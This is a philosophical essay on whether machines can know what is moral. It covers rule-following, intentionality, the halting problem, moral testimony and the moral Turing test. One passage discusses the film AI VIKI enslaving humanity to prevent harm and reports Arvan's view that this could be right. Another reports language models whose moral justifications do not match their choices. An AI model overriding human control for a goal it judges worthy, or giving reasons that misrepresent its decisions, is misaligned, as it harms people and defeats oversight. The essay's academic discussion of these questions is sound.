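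Kripke raised the same problem for machines, and Buechner (2018), in *Two New Philosophical Problems for Robo-Ethics*, extends it to robots that act among people. Suppose a calculator displays 5 when we enter 68 + 57. It may be a broken adding machine or a quus machine working correctly. The currents in its circuits are the same either way. We can call the result a breakdown only if we have already settled which function the calculator is computing, and Kripke argues that we stipulate the function because no fact about the device determines it.

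The difficulty is more serious with a surgical robot, because someone has to say whether an unexpected cut was a malfunction. Buechner asks whether robots should perform risky surgery if what they are doing depends on what people stipulate, and he asks the same about human surgeons. The comparison is apt because a surgeon's brain can break down too, and if physical facts can't determine which function a calculator computes, they can't determine which rule a surgeon's brain is following.

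Some philosophers accept this result. *A new problem for naturalizing logico-mathematical knowledge?* (2026) argues that no physical thing can objectively follow a rule of logic or mathematics by its physical properties alone, so any theory that requires people to do so is mistaken. Others reject Kripke's argument. *Kripke on functionalism and automata* argues that the usual definition of physical computation survives his criticisms without becoming circular. Neither position gives brains, considered as physical systems, an advantage over calculators. If people follow rules and calculators don't, the reason must be something other than the physical properties of their brains, perhaps their communities or their minds.

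### Original intentionality, experience and living bodies

Searle thinks people have something that programs lack. He would reject the first premise of the nurse's version of the argument if it meant that her brain processes symbols, because he thinks something is a symbol only if an observer treats it as one. By contrast, green leaves carry out photosynthesis whatever anyone thinks about them, and he believes brains produce thoughts and experiences just as independently of observers.

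His example is a car coming towards him. A computer model of vision would take in the pattern of light and print the sentence "There is a car coming toward me." In his brain, the light sets off chemical and electrical reactions that produce a conscious experience of seeing the car. He thinks the difference is easy to miss because we can use the same words to report the experience and the printout. The printout has derived intentionality, because it is about a car only in that someone reads it that way, while the experience has original intentionality, because it is about the car without needing a reader.

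One well-known reply is that we can explain understanding by breaking it into parts that don't understand. Searle discusses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's version of this reply, using the example of a computer that multiplies six by eight. The computer multiplies by repeated addition, and it adds by converting the numbers to binary and applying a few simple rules. At the bottom level, switches just turn 0s into 1s. Each level requires less intelligence than the one above, and the last requires none. If brains work like this, a brain can understand even though none of its nerve cells do.

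Searle answers that even the switches' states count as 0s and 1s only for an observer, so the explanation still needs someone to interpret the machine. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who thinks brains understand *because* they compute. But we can state the nurse's first premise in terms of physical signals instead of symbols, and Searle agrees that her brain works by such signals. He holds that they somehow cause experiences with original intentionality, but he doesn't explain what makes the resulting experience one of a car and not, say, of the light on the retina. Without such an explanation, we can't tell whether currents in silicon could do the same.

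Searle's argument is only about programs, so it doesn't show that other machines couldn't have original intentionality. Original intentionality would therefore distinguish brains from programs, but perhaps not people from every machine they could build.

Searle adds that a person doing long division consciously follows the rules, whereas a machine doesn't literally follow any. But consciously following rules isn't enough for access to meaning, since the man in Searle's Chinese room does that without understanding Chinese.

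Consciousness may help more directly with pain. A nurse who has burned her hand knows what a burn feels like, and reinterpreting the word "pain" would not make that feeling someone else's. If anything gives a person access to something morally important without further symbols, this experience does. A machine that feels nothing would lack it, however many descriptions of burns it stored.

But the nurse feels only her own pain. She judges from Ann's face and voice that Ann is in pain, and she can be wrong. Experience doesn't determine whom she is thinking about, either. If Ann had an identical twin, the nurse might have the same experience with either of them at the bedside, yet she would be thinking about the one who was there. Again, this seems to depend on what caused the experience. Consent is even further from anything she feels, since no sensation goes with another person's having agreed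 to an operation. So experience may well be needed to know why burns are bad, but it can't be all that gives people access to the facts on which their moral judgments depend.

Another possible difference is that people are living things with needs. A bacterium that swims towards poison dies, so its steering can go wrong although nobody designed it or stipulated what it was for. This offers a partial answer to Kripke. A kidney that stops filtering blood has failed, whatever anyone decides to call it, whereas the calculator that displays 5 has failed only if someone wanted it to add. (A strict Darwinian may object that kidneys merely do filter blood, and that their ancestors' success in doing so doesn't mean they are *for* filtering it.)

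But a need to stay alive doesn't explain why the bookkeeper means plus, because confusing plus with quus needn't shorten her life. The needs of a living body also give it a stake in its own welfare, whereas people ask for consent to respect someone else's wishes. A thief has the same bodily needs and still takes things without consent. A robot that had to find its own fuel and repair its own damage might share some of a living body's advantage without knowing anything about other people's consent.

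### What equal limits would prove

If none of these differences matters and people and machines are in the same position, then either L and its counterpart for brains are both false, or nobody knows what is moral. The parity objection can show that one of these is true, but not that any machine has moral knowledge.

Rejecting L removes one reason for denying that a pocket calculator knows about harm, but the calculator still knows nothing about it. Similarly, if a breath test would declare every driver in the country drunk, we should discard the test without concluding that every driver is sober. We credit the nurse with knowledge because she talks to patients, notices when one hesitates, remembers that another refused last week, and changes her mind when a colleague points out a mistake. Even if we judged a machine by the same criteria as people, as Johansson recommends, we would need separate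 evidence that it knows.

Someone could instead accept the sceptical conclusion and say that people don't know what is moral either, but the argument would then lose what made it interesting, which was that it seemed to apply to computers in particular. If it applies to everyone, it doesn't help the hospital decide whether a nurse or a program should check the consent forms. The hospital would have to compare their records, which it could have done without the argument.

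### A choice that no program can always get right

Computers face another kind of limit, unrelated to what their symbols stand for. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) demonstrate it in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* with variations on the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about whether to divert a runaway trolley from one group of people towards another.

In their early cases, neither a person nor a robot could recognise the right choice without more information. In one, you see a villainess pulling a lever to send the trolley towards some workmen, and you can stop her only by shooting her. You don't know that rust has jammed the lever, so you can't tell that the right choice is not to shoot.

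In the last case, the villainess, an engineer who says she has reformed, delivers the software for a new automatic switch. A robot has to decide whether to detain her, and it has the complete source code and no deadline. It should detain her if any input would make the software send a train onto a track where people are working, and let her go otherwise. The code determines which choice is right, but no program can make the right choice for all possible software.

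The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop when run on a given input. If a program H could always do this, we could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own text. D then loops forever if H outputs "yes" and stops if H outputs "no". If we run D on its own text and it stops, H must have output "no", meaning that D would not stop. If D runs forever, H must have output "yes", meaning that it would. H is wrong in either case, so no such program can exist.

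The engineer can build the halting problem into her switch. She picks a program B and an input y. Her software receives a signal of some length n, runs B on y for n steps, and sends the train towards the workmen if B has stopped by then, or the safe way if it hasn't. The software always finishes promptly, within c × n + c steps for some fixed number c. But some signal will send the train towards the workmen if and only if B eventually stops on y. A robot that could always tell whether such a switch is safe could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

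The robot can still test signals of every length in turn. If the switch is dangerous, it will eventually find a signal that proves it. If the switch is safe, the tests will go on forever, and an innocent woman will stay in custody. Englert and colleagues concede that such cases may be rare and artificial. As a practical remedy, they recommend requiring producers to supply a proof that their software meets its specification. A computer can check a finished proof in a finite time, even though no program can always find one.

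This limit differs from the one in the argument from the T-scheme. The robot might fully understand what trains, workmen and deaths are. L even allows it access to whatever the form of its symbols determines, and the form of the code determines whether the switch is safe. The robot fails because no procedure can work out the answer in every case.

### Passamonti's drone and Rice's theorem

In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) draws a much broader conclusion from the halting problem. He imagines a military drone that has learned three commitments from data: to destroy military targets, to minimise collateral damage and to respect international law. After the drone decides to strike an air base, civilians gather beside the target. The drone will carry out the strike unless it reaches a new decision.

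Passamonti then argues that, because of the halting problem, a separate "Moral Checking Machine" couldn't determine in advance whether the drone will reach a decision. The drone might therefore kill the civilians without having chosen to, because it was still calculating. He concludes that machines that learn their moral principles from data can't be moral agents, because nobody can guarantee that they will always reach a decision.

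But the halting problem only rules out a checker that works for every possible program, which leaves open a checker for this drone. Engineers could also give the drone a timer that cancels the strike unless the drone approves it again within two seconds. A program with such a timer always reaches a result. It might cancel a strike that it should have carried out, but that would be an ordinary mistake rather than an endless calculation.

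Passamonti's standard is also very demanding. He requires a moral agent to decide consistently, in all circumstances and in time, and he says that a human operator "would always decide on a new action". He gives no proof of this claim, and it isn't true of the operators we know about, who can faint, panic or take too long consulting a superior.

A related argument concerns Rice's theorem, which extends the result about halting. By this theorem, if a property depends only on what a program outputs for each input, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can tell, for every program, whether it has that property. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that this does not rule out a program that could sort moral machines from the rest. He is correcting a 2021 paper by Alfonseca and colleagues about controlling very intelligent machines,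 not Passamonti, who relies on the halting problem itself.

Fox's point is that the theorem covers only traits that depend entirely on inputs and outputs. How many internal states a Turing machine has, for example, makes no difference to the theorem, and a program can find out by counting them. (Fox calls input-output traits "semantic", but he doesn't mean that they concern what symbols stand for.)

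He conjectures that being moral isn't an input-output trait, because a moral machine has to be reasonably quick. His example is a driverless bus carrying twenty schoolchildren. It has less than a second to choose between going over a 400-metre bluff, hitting a cyclist, and hitting a car full of elderly people. Two programs might give the same answer to this and every other problem, but if one of them takes an hour, the bus will go over the edge before that program finishes. Both programs compute the same function, but only the faster one could count as moral, so Rice's theorem wouldn't apply.

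A program still might not be able to identify all the moral machines. Fox proves that some traits the theorem doesn't cover are also undecidable, and he leaves the case of moral machines open until someone defines them more precisely. His correction doesn't affect the result about the engineer's switch, because Englert and colleagues derived it directly from the halting problem.

### Whether undecidability binds people

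Englert and colleagues make no claim about a human guard who checks the engineer's code by hand. Fox accepts the physical Church–Turing thesis, according to which a Turing machine can compute anything that a physical process can. He reasons that quantum mechanics appears to describe everything in nature, that a quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and that an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, although perhaps very slowly. Brains are physical systems, so if the thesis is true, no human guard could judge every possible switch correctly either.

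Nobody has proved the thesis, and Penrose, for one, believes that human understanding goes beyond anything a computer could do. But people don't seem to have any special ability to solve the halting problem. Suppose the engineer's software sends the train towards the workmen as soon as it finds an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes. To declare the switch safe, the guard would have to prove that there is no such number. That claim is Goldbach's conjecture, which the best mathematicians have failed to prove for more than 250 years.

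People usually have to act without a method that is certain to give the right answer. In September 1983, the computers of the Soviet early-warning system showed five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had orders to report any launch at once. As Seo and Thorson recount, he doubted that a real alert could have passed the system's 28 or 29 levels of checks so quickly, and the radar operators had reported nothing. He told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. He was sure he had been right only after about 23 minutes had passed without an explosion.

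Seo and Thorson's assumptions imply that some set of rules would have reproduced Petrov's decision, although they ask how a programmer could have identified those rules beforehand. Petrov had no procedure that would have given the right answer to every possible alarm. He had some evidence, he understood what was at stake, and he could have been wrong. If that was enough for him to know that he shouldn't report an attack, the halting problem gives us no reason to demand more of a machine.

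## What moral knowledge needs besides meaning

Suppose a machine's symbols do have meaning for it, so that it can think about harm and consent and not just store the words. It may still not know which of its operations are wrong. Even people who understand every word in front of them sometimes do wrong without knowing it, and this happens in several ways.

### A clerk and a deportation form

Imagine a clerk in an immigration office who stamps deportation forms. One form orders a journalist deported to a country where the police will torture her for what she has written. The clerk stamps it, although he shouldn't. We can explain this in at least four ways.

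A man who stamps a form may not know what it is about. Perhaps he can't read the language, like the man in Searle's Chinese room, and is following an instruction to stamp every form with a cross in box 9.

He may understand the form but not know what will happen once he stamps it. If his office's report on the country predates a coup, he may believe the journalist will be safe there.

A person may know that foreigners are being tortured but lack the moral standard by which it matters, because he thinks their suffering doesn't count.

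Or he may know that stamping the form is wrong but not care, because it is nearly five o'clock and he wants to go home.

A translation would help only a clerk who can't read the form, and recent news would help only a clerk relying on an old report. A clerk who thinks foreigners matter less would have to change his moral views. A clerk who wants to go home already has all the information he needs.

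The argument from the T-scheme describes only the clerk who can't read the form. Consider this equivalence:

> "The police will torture her" is true if and only if the police will torture her.

The other clerks can all think about the condition on the right. The clerk with the old report lacks evidence that it holds, but the argument's premises about symbols don't concern evidence. The clerk who discounts foreigners has the evidence too. He even understands the word "wrong", much as someone who believes that 91 is a prime number understands "prime" but misapplies it. (91 is 7 times 13.)

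Philosophers disagree about whether the clerk who wants to go home lacks any knowledge. Some hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has at least a slight motive to avoid it. On that view, a clerk who felt no reluctance wouldn't really believe that stamping the form was wrong. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, mentions the opposite possibility, that psychopaths may understand moral concepts and apply them correctly but have no motive to act on them.

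*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports a similar gap in language models. It rates the moral explanations and choices of 13 models on a scale of stages of moral reasoning, and finds that some models give high-stage justifications for low-stage choices. These models may know better and not care, but a model that had only learned how good moral explanations sound would show the same mismatch.

### Verdicts, testimony and understanding

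Suppose a colleague whom the clerk has good reason to trust tells him that it would be wrong to stamp the journalist's form. He believes her and leaves the form unstamped on his desk. The next day, while she is on holiday, he gets a form for a man whom a militia will kill because of who he married. If the clerk learned only that stamping yesterday's form would be wrong, he doesn't know whether to stamp this one.

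The clerk lacks moral understanding, a grasp of why an act is right or wrong. Semler quotes six abilities that the philosopher Alison Hills considers necessary for it. The clerk must be able to follow someone else's explanation that deporting the journalist is wrong because the police would torture her, and to explain this in his own words. He must be able to conclude that deporting her is wrong, or probably wrong, when he is told about the torture, and to give the reason when he is told that it is wrong. He must also be able to do both in similar cases, such as that of the man and the militia.

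Correct verdicts don't guarantee moral knowledge. An excellent judge might go through every form in an office and give the clerk's computer a list of those it must not approve. The computer would then be right about every form on the list, but it couldn't use the list to judge a new form.

Accepting a moral claim on trusted testimony raises a subtler problem. Sliwa discusses the case of Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat but realises that eating it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a trustworthy friend and accepts the answer that eating meat is wrong. Many people find this odd, although they wouldn't object to Eleanor taking her friend's word that it is raining.

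Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, considers several explanations of what is wrong with relying on testimony for moral beliefs. There may be no moral knowledge, or testimony may be unable to transmit it. It might instead be that people ought to seek moral understanding, or that relying on testimony damages their character. Only the first two explanations imply that Eleanor, who relies on testimony, doesn't *know* that eating meat is wrong. If one of the others is correct, she can know it, but there is something wrong with how she came to know it.

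Kant gives some support to the explanation in terms of understanding, because he thought that we should do our duty because it is our duty. As *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* points out, someone who acts only because a friend told her to doesn't meet this standard, whereas Hills thinks that someone who grasps the reasons can. Hills also describes a virtuous person as "her own moral compass", a phrase that *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* takes up. The clerk doesn't fit this description, because the clerk relies on a reliable colleague for moral guidance.

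Fileva, in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, agrees that something is wrong with relying on moral testimony, but argues that the explanation based on understanding fails, as do its main rivals. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can itself be a source of understanding when it is cooperative and not just deferential. For example, the colleague might go through the form with the clerk and answer his questions until he could handle the next form alone.

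In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa rejects Hills's list as too narrow. She thinks moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong. Someone may see at once that the journalist's form is wrong but be unable to say why. Unlike Hills, Sliwa can credit that person with moral understanding. They would also disagree about a program that knew the right answer in every new case but couldn't explain any of its answers.

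If testimony can pass on moral knowledge, a machine whose symbols had meaning for it might learn from someone reliable that an operation was wrong, just as the hospital courier learned that he could deliver the sealed box. A defender of the argument from the T-scheme could rule this out only by using "know" to mean what Hills calls understanding.

### "Cruel" and other thick words

Suppose the law forbids cruel deportations. "Cruel" is a thick word because it both describes an act and condemns it, whereas "wrong" is thin because it condemns an act but barely describes it.

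Jakob Stenseke discusses thick words, which both describe and evaluate, in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*. Simon Blackburn and R. M. Hare thought we could separate the two parts. If so, a programmer could write a test for the descriptive part of "cruel", such as "causes severe suffering", and add that anything that passes it is bad. But a surgeon who amputates a trapped man's leg without anaesthetic causes severe suffering without being cruel. The programmer might therefore write "causes unnecessary suffering". That brings in another evaluation, because whether suffering is necessary depends partly on which aims are worth it.

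A longer description might still succeed. Hilary Putnam and Bernard Williams thought none would, because fact and value can't be separated in such words. If they are right, the clerk who thinks foreigners don't matter may not fully understand "cruel", since he can't tell which new cases it covers. Lacking a moral standard would then be partly a failure to understand meaning. But the argument from the T-scheme still wouldn't apply to him. His failure would come from having the wrong values, whereas computers, according to that argument, fail because they respond only to form.

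Stenseke describes three ways of treating moral words in a machine. The first, cognitivism, takes moral sentences to be true or false. A program could compute with them if someone first worked out what all the words mean, which is feasible only in a very small world. Stenseke's example is a toaster with sensors that distinguish underdone, done and burnt toast, for which "this toast is bad!" could express a fact about the toast.

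Stenseke suggests, by analogy with Rice's theorem, that no moral language can be decidable while people disagree about what moral words mean. In other words, no program could always apply such a language correctly. The analogy doesn't seem to establish this. If one official thinks a "long" detention starts at thirty days and another says sixty, a computer can easily apply either rule. Their disagreement gives us reason to wonder which rule to use, but it doesn't prove that no program could follow the right one.

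The remaining approach, which follows Wittgenstein, explains moral words by their use. Moral sentences might express emotions, convey attitudes or recommend actions without being true or false. This would be awkward for the argument from the T-scheme. If "deporting her is cruel" is neither true nor false, it has no truth condition, so there is no right side for either computers or people to access.

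We might still be able to reason about what to do. In 1937, Jørgen Jørgensen gave the example "Love your neighbour as yourself; love yourself; therefore, love your neighbour." This looks like a valid argument, although commands don't seem to be true or false. Logicians have since built several systems for reasoning about obligations, and some treat norms as things we comply with or violate. A machine could use such a system without moral truth conditions, but it would still need to know whether the police were going to torture the journalist.

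### Three options for programmers

Arvan argues in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* that programmers who want a machine to follow moral principles have three options for interpreting the words, and that each leads to bad results.

Programmers can define moral terms strictly. For example, they might interpret Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as means as a ban on using physical force against anyone who hasn't used it first. The machine then couldn't drag someone off an unsafe bridge. Adding exceptions doesn't solve this, because people disagree about which ones to allow. At the immigration office, the software might count a deportation as cruel only if the destination is on a list of ten countries, and the journalist's country might be missing from the list because its coup was too recent.

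Programmers can let the machine choose between interpretations, but it may then find loopholes, as people do. Someone who watches an enemy drown may tell himself that he didn't kill the man but only failed to help. In the film *I, Robot*, a computer called VIKI has to prevent humans from coming to harm, and decides to enslave them for their own protection. Programmers could rule out VIKI's interpretation, but Arvan thinks that temporarily enslaving humanity might be right if nothing else would prevent a nuclear war that killed everyone. A rule that closed the loophole could therefore be too strict. The immigration software might likewise reason that the government only puts the journalist on a plane and that the foreign police are responsible for any cruelty.

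Designers can also let the machine learn the meanings from human behaviour. Arvan expects such a machine to learn theft and murder too, and to be better at them than we are. Software trained on the office's past decisions would learn from the clerk who discounted foreigners. This is a serious problem for a system that imitates what people do, but less so for one that learns from what they approve of on reflection, because people condemn much of their own behaviour. Their considered judgments can still be prejudiced.

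Arvan thinks people solve the problem by imagining different pasts and futures and then negotiating over how to interpret their principles. He argues that machines could eventually do this more reliably than we do. But a clerk who thinks foreigners' suffering doesn't count can imagine the journalist's torture in detail and remain unmoved, and negotiation would help only if one of the negotiators took the journalist's side.

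### Whose decision it is

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) argues that a machine could give all the right verdicts and still produce only a shallow imitation of ethics. He imagines a man called Adam, whose father is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors stop treatment, the father will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they continue, he will probably live for another ten years in poorer health. Adam consults an app that very accurately predicts what a panel of ethics experts would advise, does what it suggests, and sleeps well.

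Sparrow thinks Adam has hardly thought at all. We wouldn't say this of Brian, who uses an app to calculate what a mortgage will cost, or of Charles, who takes an engineer's advice about a noise in his car. Following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow explains that a calculation or a repair is the same problem whoever solves it, whereas a moral decision belongs to a particular person. If Adam later feels remorse, it will be for his own decision, not the app's calculations.

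Moral advice is personal too. We listen to someone who has faced a similar choice because her life gives weight to words that would otherwise be banal. A machine has no such life. It also lacks a face and body that could show others whether it was sincere, so Sparrow thinks we couldn't tell a wise machine from a foolish one. He also finds it hard to imagine that guilt could blight a machine's life or that forgiveness could transform it.

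These examples show more about responsibility than about knowledge. Adam couldn't have handed his decision to the wisest person alive either, but that person might have known what Adam should do. Sparrow himself accepts that a moral decision isn't right just because someone approves of it. So if the office's software warned the clerk that deporting the journalist was wrong, the warning would be correct whatever the software's life had been like. Sparrow could reply that the warning would be mere information, like a sentence in a book, and that wisdom also depends on whether someone's thinking is deep or shallow, compassionate or mean. That is plausible, but people know many moral truths without being wise.

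### Freedom and reasons of one's own

*Computer systems* (Johnson, 2006) gives a different reason for denying that computers can be moral agents. On the traditional account that Johnson adopts, an agent's mental states, including an intention to act, cause it to do something that affects someone who can be helped or harmed. A computer that sends a signal to switch off a life-support machine meets every condition except having these mental states. Johnson stresses the intention to act, which she thinks arises from freedom. John and Jack may have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, and each may have a gun within reach, but only John shoots, because only he chooses to.

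Johnson calls computers and landmines, but not rocks, "moral entities", which play a part in human actions without being agents themselves. If a landmine kills a child years after a war, its designer and the soldiers who laid it didn't intend to kill that child, but their intentions explain why it was there and why it exploded. On this view, software that approves the journalist's deportation isn't morally neutral, but it acts only together with its designers and the officials who use it.

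One objection is that some computers don't behave deterministically, so they might be free too. Johnson answers that we have no way of knowing whether they are free in the way humans are. That is a reason to doubt that computers can be moral agents, but she concludes that they *never* can be. She also admits that human freedom is "somewhat mysterious", which makes it hard to show that no machine could have it.

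Powers (2013), in *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, builds on his earlier work with Johnson but reaches the opposite conclusion. For him, a moral agent is anything that acts for its own reasons and in doing so harms or benefits a being whose harm matters morally. Those reasons consist of states, such as beliefs and plans, that are about something and cause the agent's actions. If a computer represents where Jones is standing and that Jones is to be killed, and these states cause it to kill him, Powers would be tempted to call it a moral agent. He would not if an electrical surge had set off the weapon.

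Powers denies that such states need consciousness. He points out that a book has content and isn't conscious. When critics say that a computer's states mean nothing to the computer, he asks what evidence they could have. We can't inspect another person's reasons either, and a brain scan shows blood-oxygen levels, not beliefs.

But a lack of evidence that a computer's states are meaningless to it isn't evidence that they are meaningful. We could ask Powers's question about a thermostat too. The book is also a poor example, because its intentionality is only derived. Even if a computer had its own reasons, it might not have moral knowledge. A fox that kills a hen acts for its own reasons and harms the hen, but knows nothing about right and wrong. Powers expects future computers to recognise that other beings matter, but his definition of a moral agent doesn't require this further ability.

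### Whether a machine would have to feel anything

Semler imagines engineers who want to build a robot that is a moral agent but can't make it conscious. It would process information about injuries without ever feeling pain. She argues that it could still have four capacities that moral agency requires: acting, possessing moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding those reasons.

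Semler observes that many beliefs don't feel like anything, such as Kaitlyn's belief that Switzerland is a country, which leads her to take her passport to Zurich. Similarly, the robot could have a concept of pain without knowing how pain feels. It could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that pain changes how they act, and that causing it is bad. As for understanding, Hills's six abilities are all abilities to reason, and Semler thinks none of them requires feeling.

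If she is right, a robot clerk that had never felt anything could know that the police would torture the journalist, conclude that it must not approve the form, and explain why. It could also care, in the sense of wanting the journalist to be safe. Semler thinks desires move us to act whether or not we feel anything when we have them.

Raffaele Rodogno thinks we can't master the word "wrong" without moral emotions. He compares moral words to colour words. A blind woman with a device that identifies the frequency of light could say which things are red, but she couldn't grasp why red affects people's moods as it does. Semler replies that she can learn how colours affect people, and that it would be too strict to say she has no concept of red.

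Carissa Véliz raises a more serious difficulty. She accepts that we can understand pains we have never had, but thinks we need some experience of pleasure and pain to do so. Semler's human examples are all consistent with her view. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why being one matters morally, but has probably been frightened or homesick.

Semler answers that our own feelings are a poor guide to other people's. If Mel, who has been sad, claimed on that basis to understand depression, a depressed person could fairly object. The example shows that having had some bad feelings isn't enough to understand worse ones. Véliz claims only that it is necessary, so the example doesn't refute her. Semler concedes that her own claim is partly speculative, because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. But she thinks her opponents must explain what feeling adds.

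They have a better case about understanding than about knowledge. The robot clerk could learn from people who have felt pain that torture is terrible, and that would be enough to know that it mustn't send the journalist to be tortured, but it might still not grasp what makes torture so terrible. Sliwa, who thinks first-hand experience helps us understand wrongs, would take this gap seriously. As Semler notes, though, Sliwa also allows that people can reach moral understanding in other ways.

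### Who could keep the conclusion

If the premises about symbols fail, anyone who still believes computers can't know whether their operations are moral needs another reason. Sparrow offers one, if "know" means having the kind of understanding a wise person has. His points about lives, faces and remorse would apply even to a machine that understood every word it used.

Véliz and Rodogno could also limit the conclusion to machines that feel nothing. They would have to replace "a computer cannot know" with "a computer cannot know unless it is conscious", and then find out whether a computer could be conscious. Semler thinks Johnson and Stahl assume a similar requirement without stating it.

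Johnson's point about freedom supports a conclusion about agency, not knowledge. If a guard forced the clerk at gunpoint to stamp the form, the clerk would still know that deporting the journalist was wrong. Johnson also denies that computers have any mental states. That would rule out knowledge, since knowing something involves believing it, but she says much less to defend this claim than she says about freedom. Someone who already grants that a machine can think about harm has no reason to accept that claim.

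Powers and Semler would reject the conclusion, as would Arvan, who expects machines to become better than people at interpreting moral principles. None of them has to claim that present machines have moral knowledge. Powers is writing about future computers, and Semler says that cash machines and simple chatbots aren't moral agents.

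## What behaviour and internal states can show

Suppose a hospital asks a nurse and a chatbot whether a surgeon may operate on a woman who signed the consent form under sedation. Both say no, because she was in no state to weigh the risks. The nurse understands why this matters. The chatbot may understand it too, or it may only have produced the words that usually follow such a question.

To try to find out which, researchers have asked chatbots more questions, changed the details of the cases, and examined the calculations inside chatbots while they answer.

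### The moral Turing test

In 2000, the philosopher Colin Allen and colleagues proposed the moral Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer's moral judgments from a person's. They adapted it from Turing's 1950 test, in which the conversation could be about anything.

A computer could fail the test by behaving better than people do, because the judge might soon guess what it was if it never made excuses for its friends. A computer that shared our prejudices might pass. Allen and colleagues therefore suggested a comparative version, in which the judge decides whose responses are more moral. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015), in *Issues in robot ethics*, favour this version because they think we may reasonably demand more of robots than of people. But the result then depends on the judge's own moral views. For example, an immigration clerk who thinks foreigners' suffering doesn't count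 would choose the responses that agreed with him.

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm also doubt that any system could pass in every situation. They start from the logician Arthur Prior, who held that we could infer our obligations automatically if we had a complete description of the situation and of the relevant moral rules. We never have one, so engineers have to settle for a limited domain, and there will probably always be a special case outside it where the system fails. For example, a program that checks consent might do well until a patient's twin signed for her. A nurse might miss that too, so one such failure wouldn't show that the program understood nothing.

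In *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, Thomas and Hussain (2023) object that the moral Turing test examines how well a machine talks about morality, while morality is mainly about what we do. This is a good reason not to put a machine in charge of a hospital ward just because it converses well. It is a weaker reason to reject the test as evidence of moral knowledge, since someone who speaks perceptively about honesty and then cheats on his taxes probably knows that cheating is wrong.

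Arnold and Scheutz (2016) argue in *Against the moral Turing test* that engineers should verify a system's decisions instead of having judges question it. The system would have to be transparent and explicitly represent how it applied its norms. A hospital could then check that the rule "never operate without consent" had blocked an operation. But the rule would itself be a string of symbols, so a defender of the argument from the T-scheme would still ask what "consent" meant to the system. The method also doesn't suit language models, which learn from text and contain no list of norms to inspect.

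The test's most recent defender is more modest about what it can do. Bohn (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, calls it a good sufficiency test for whether an artificial intelligence acts morally. In other words, passing is enough to show that the machine acts morally, but failing doesn't show that it doesn't. Winning a chess tournament is a sufficiency test in this sense, because the winner can certainly play chess and so, perhaps, can everyone who lost. This deals neatly with the computer that fails by being too good. (Bohn defended the test again in 2025, after a response from the philosopher Diane Proudfoot.)

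A machine could pass a behavioural test of morality by imitation. Suppose one student has understood an ethics course and another has memorised the model answers to last year's exam. If the examiner sets the same questions again, both get full marks. If acting morally requires grasping the reasons for an act, then passing the test isn't sufficient. If it doesn't, a machine could act morally without knowing what it was doing. *When is any agent a moral agent?* (2013) rejects a single litmus test and recommends mapping what kind of moral agency something has, and how much. The examiner could do something similar by asking new questions and seeing where the second student's answers go wrong.

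### Johansson's two thought experiments

Johansson argues that the possibility of imitation should not worry us. She thinks nobody can tell whether a person or a robot has more than a syntactic understanding of a moral situation, so she would judge both by their behaviour and reasons. She would hold a robot morally responsible if it passed the moral Turing test. Her essay concerns future robots, not those that existed in 2010.

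She supports this with two thought experiments. In one, someone transfers a human mind into a computer. We can imagine the mind is a nurse's, and that she still remembers her patients and still objects when a surgeon wants to skip the consent form. It would seem arbitrary to say that the nurse stopped understanding consent on the day of the transfer.

But this description assumes that the nurse's mind is in the computer. Searle would say that the engineers copied only a program, and that the computer now simulates a woman who understood consent. The example will persuade people who already think a mind can survive such a transfer.

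In the other thought experiment, aliens have lived among us for years, kept their promises, and comforted us when we were ill. Then a surgeon opens one up and finds the circuits of a robot. Most of us wouldn't conclude that the aliens had never known what a promise was.

If that reaction is right, it counts against L, the premise that a computer has access only to the form of its symbols and whatever that form determines. However, the aliens presumably developed their ideas of harm and promising before they met us, so they can't have copied ours, whereas a chatbot has learned from an enormous amount of human writing about harm and promises. This difference matters because how a machine came to give its answers is also evidence. If we discovered that the aliens' makers had recorded human conversations for decades and built the robots to reproduce them, we would have a reason to reconsider,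 even though the robots' behaviour would be exactly the same.

Johansson claims that nobody can decide who really understands. If she means that we can't be certain, she is right, but we can't be certain of most things and still have better or worse evidence for them. If she means that there is no evidence at all, then passing the test isn't evidence of understanding, and her proposal is only about whom to hold responsible. Nobody would have evidence for L either, because nobody could have found out that computers have only syntactic understanding.

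Gerdes and Øhrstrøm would reject even the point about responsibility. They think a robot could pass the test without being free to put its own interests first, as long as it had a representation of what acting freely means. They see passing as only an early step towards an artificial moral agent.

We also learn less from a machine's stated reasons than we did when Johansson wrote. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, all the models' justifications came mostly from the two highest of psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning, which is very different from the pattern in human adults. The models appealed to principles such as human dignity and reasoned in much the same way whatever the dilemma. A person who did this might be unusually wise, or might have learned which phrases impress people.

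### How people rate machines' moral judgments

Aharoni and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried a version of the test on a representative sample of 299 American adults. The participants read moral evaluations, some by people and some by OpenAI's GPT-4. At first they assumed that people had written all of them, and answered questions such as "Which responder is more morally virtuous?" The researchers then asked them to identify the computer's evaluations. The researchers hadn't told GPT-4 to pretend to be human.

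Participants rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above the human ones on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. They also identified the computer more often than chance. GPT-4 therefore did well by the standard of the comparative test but failed the original one.

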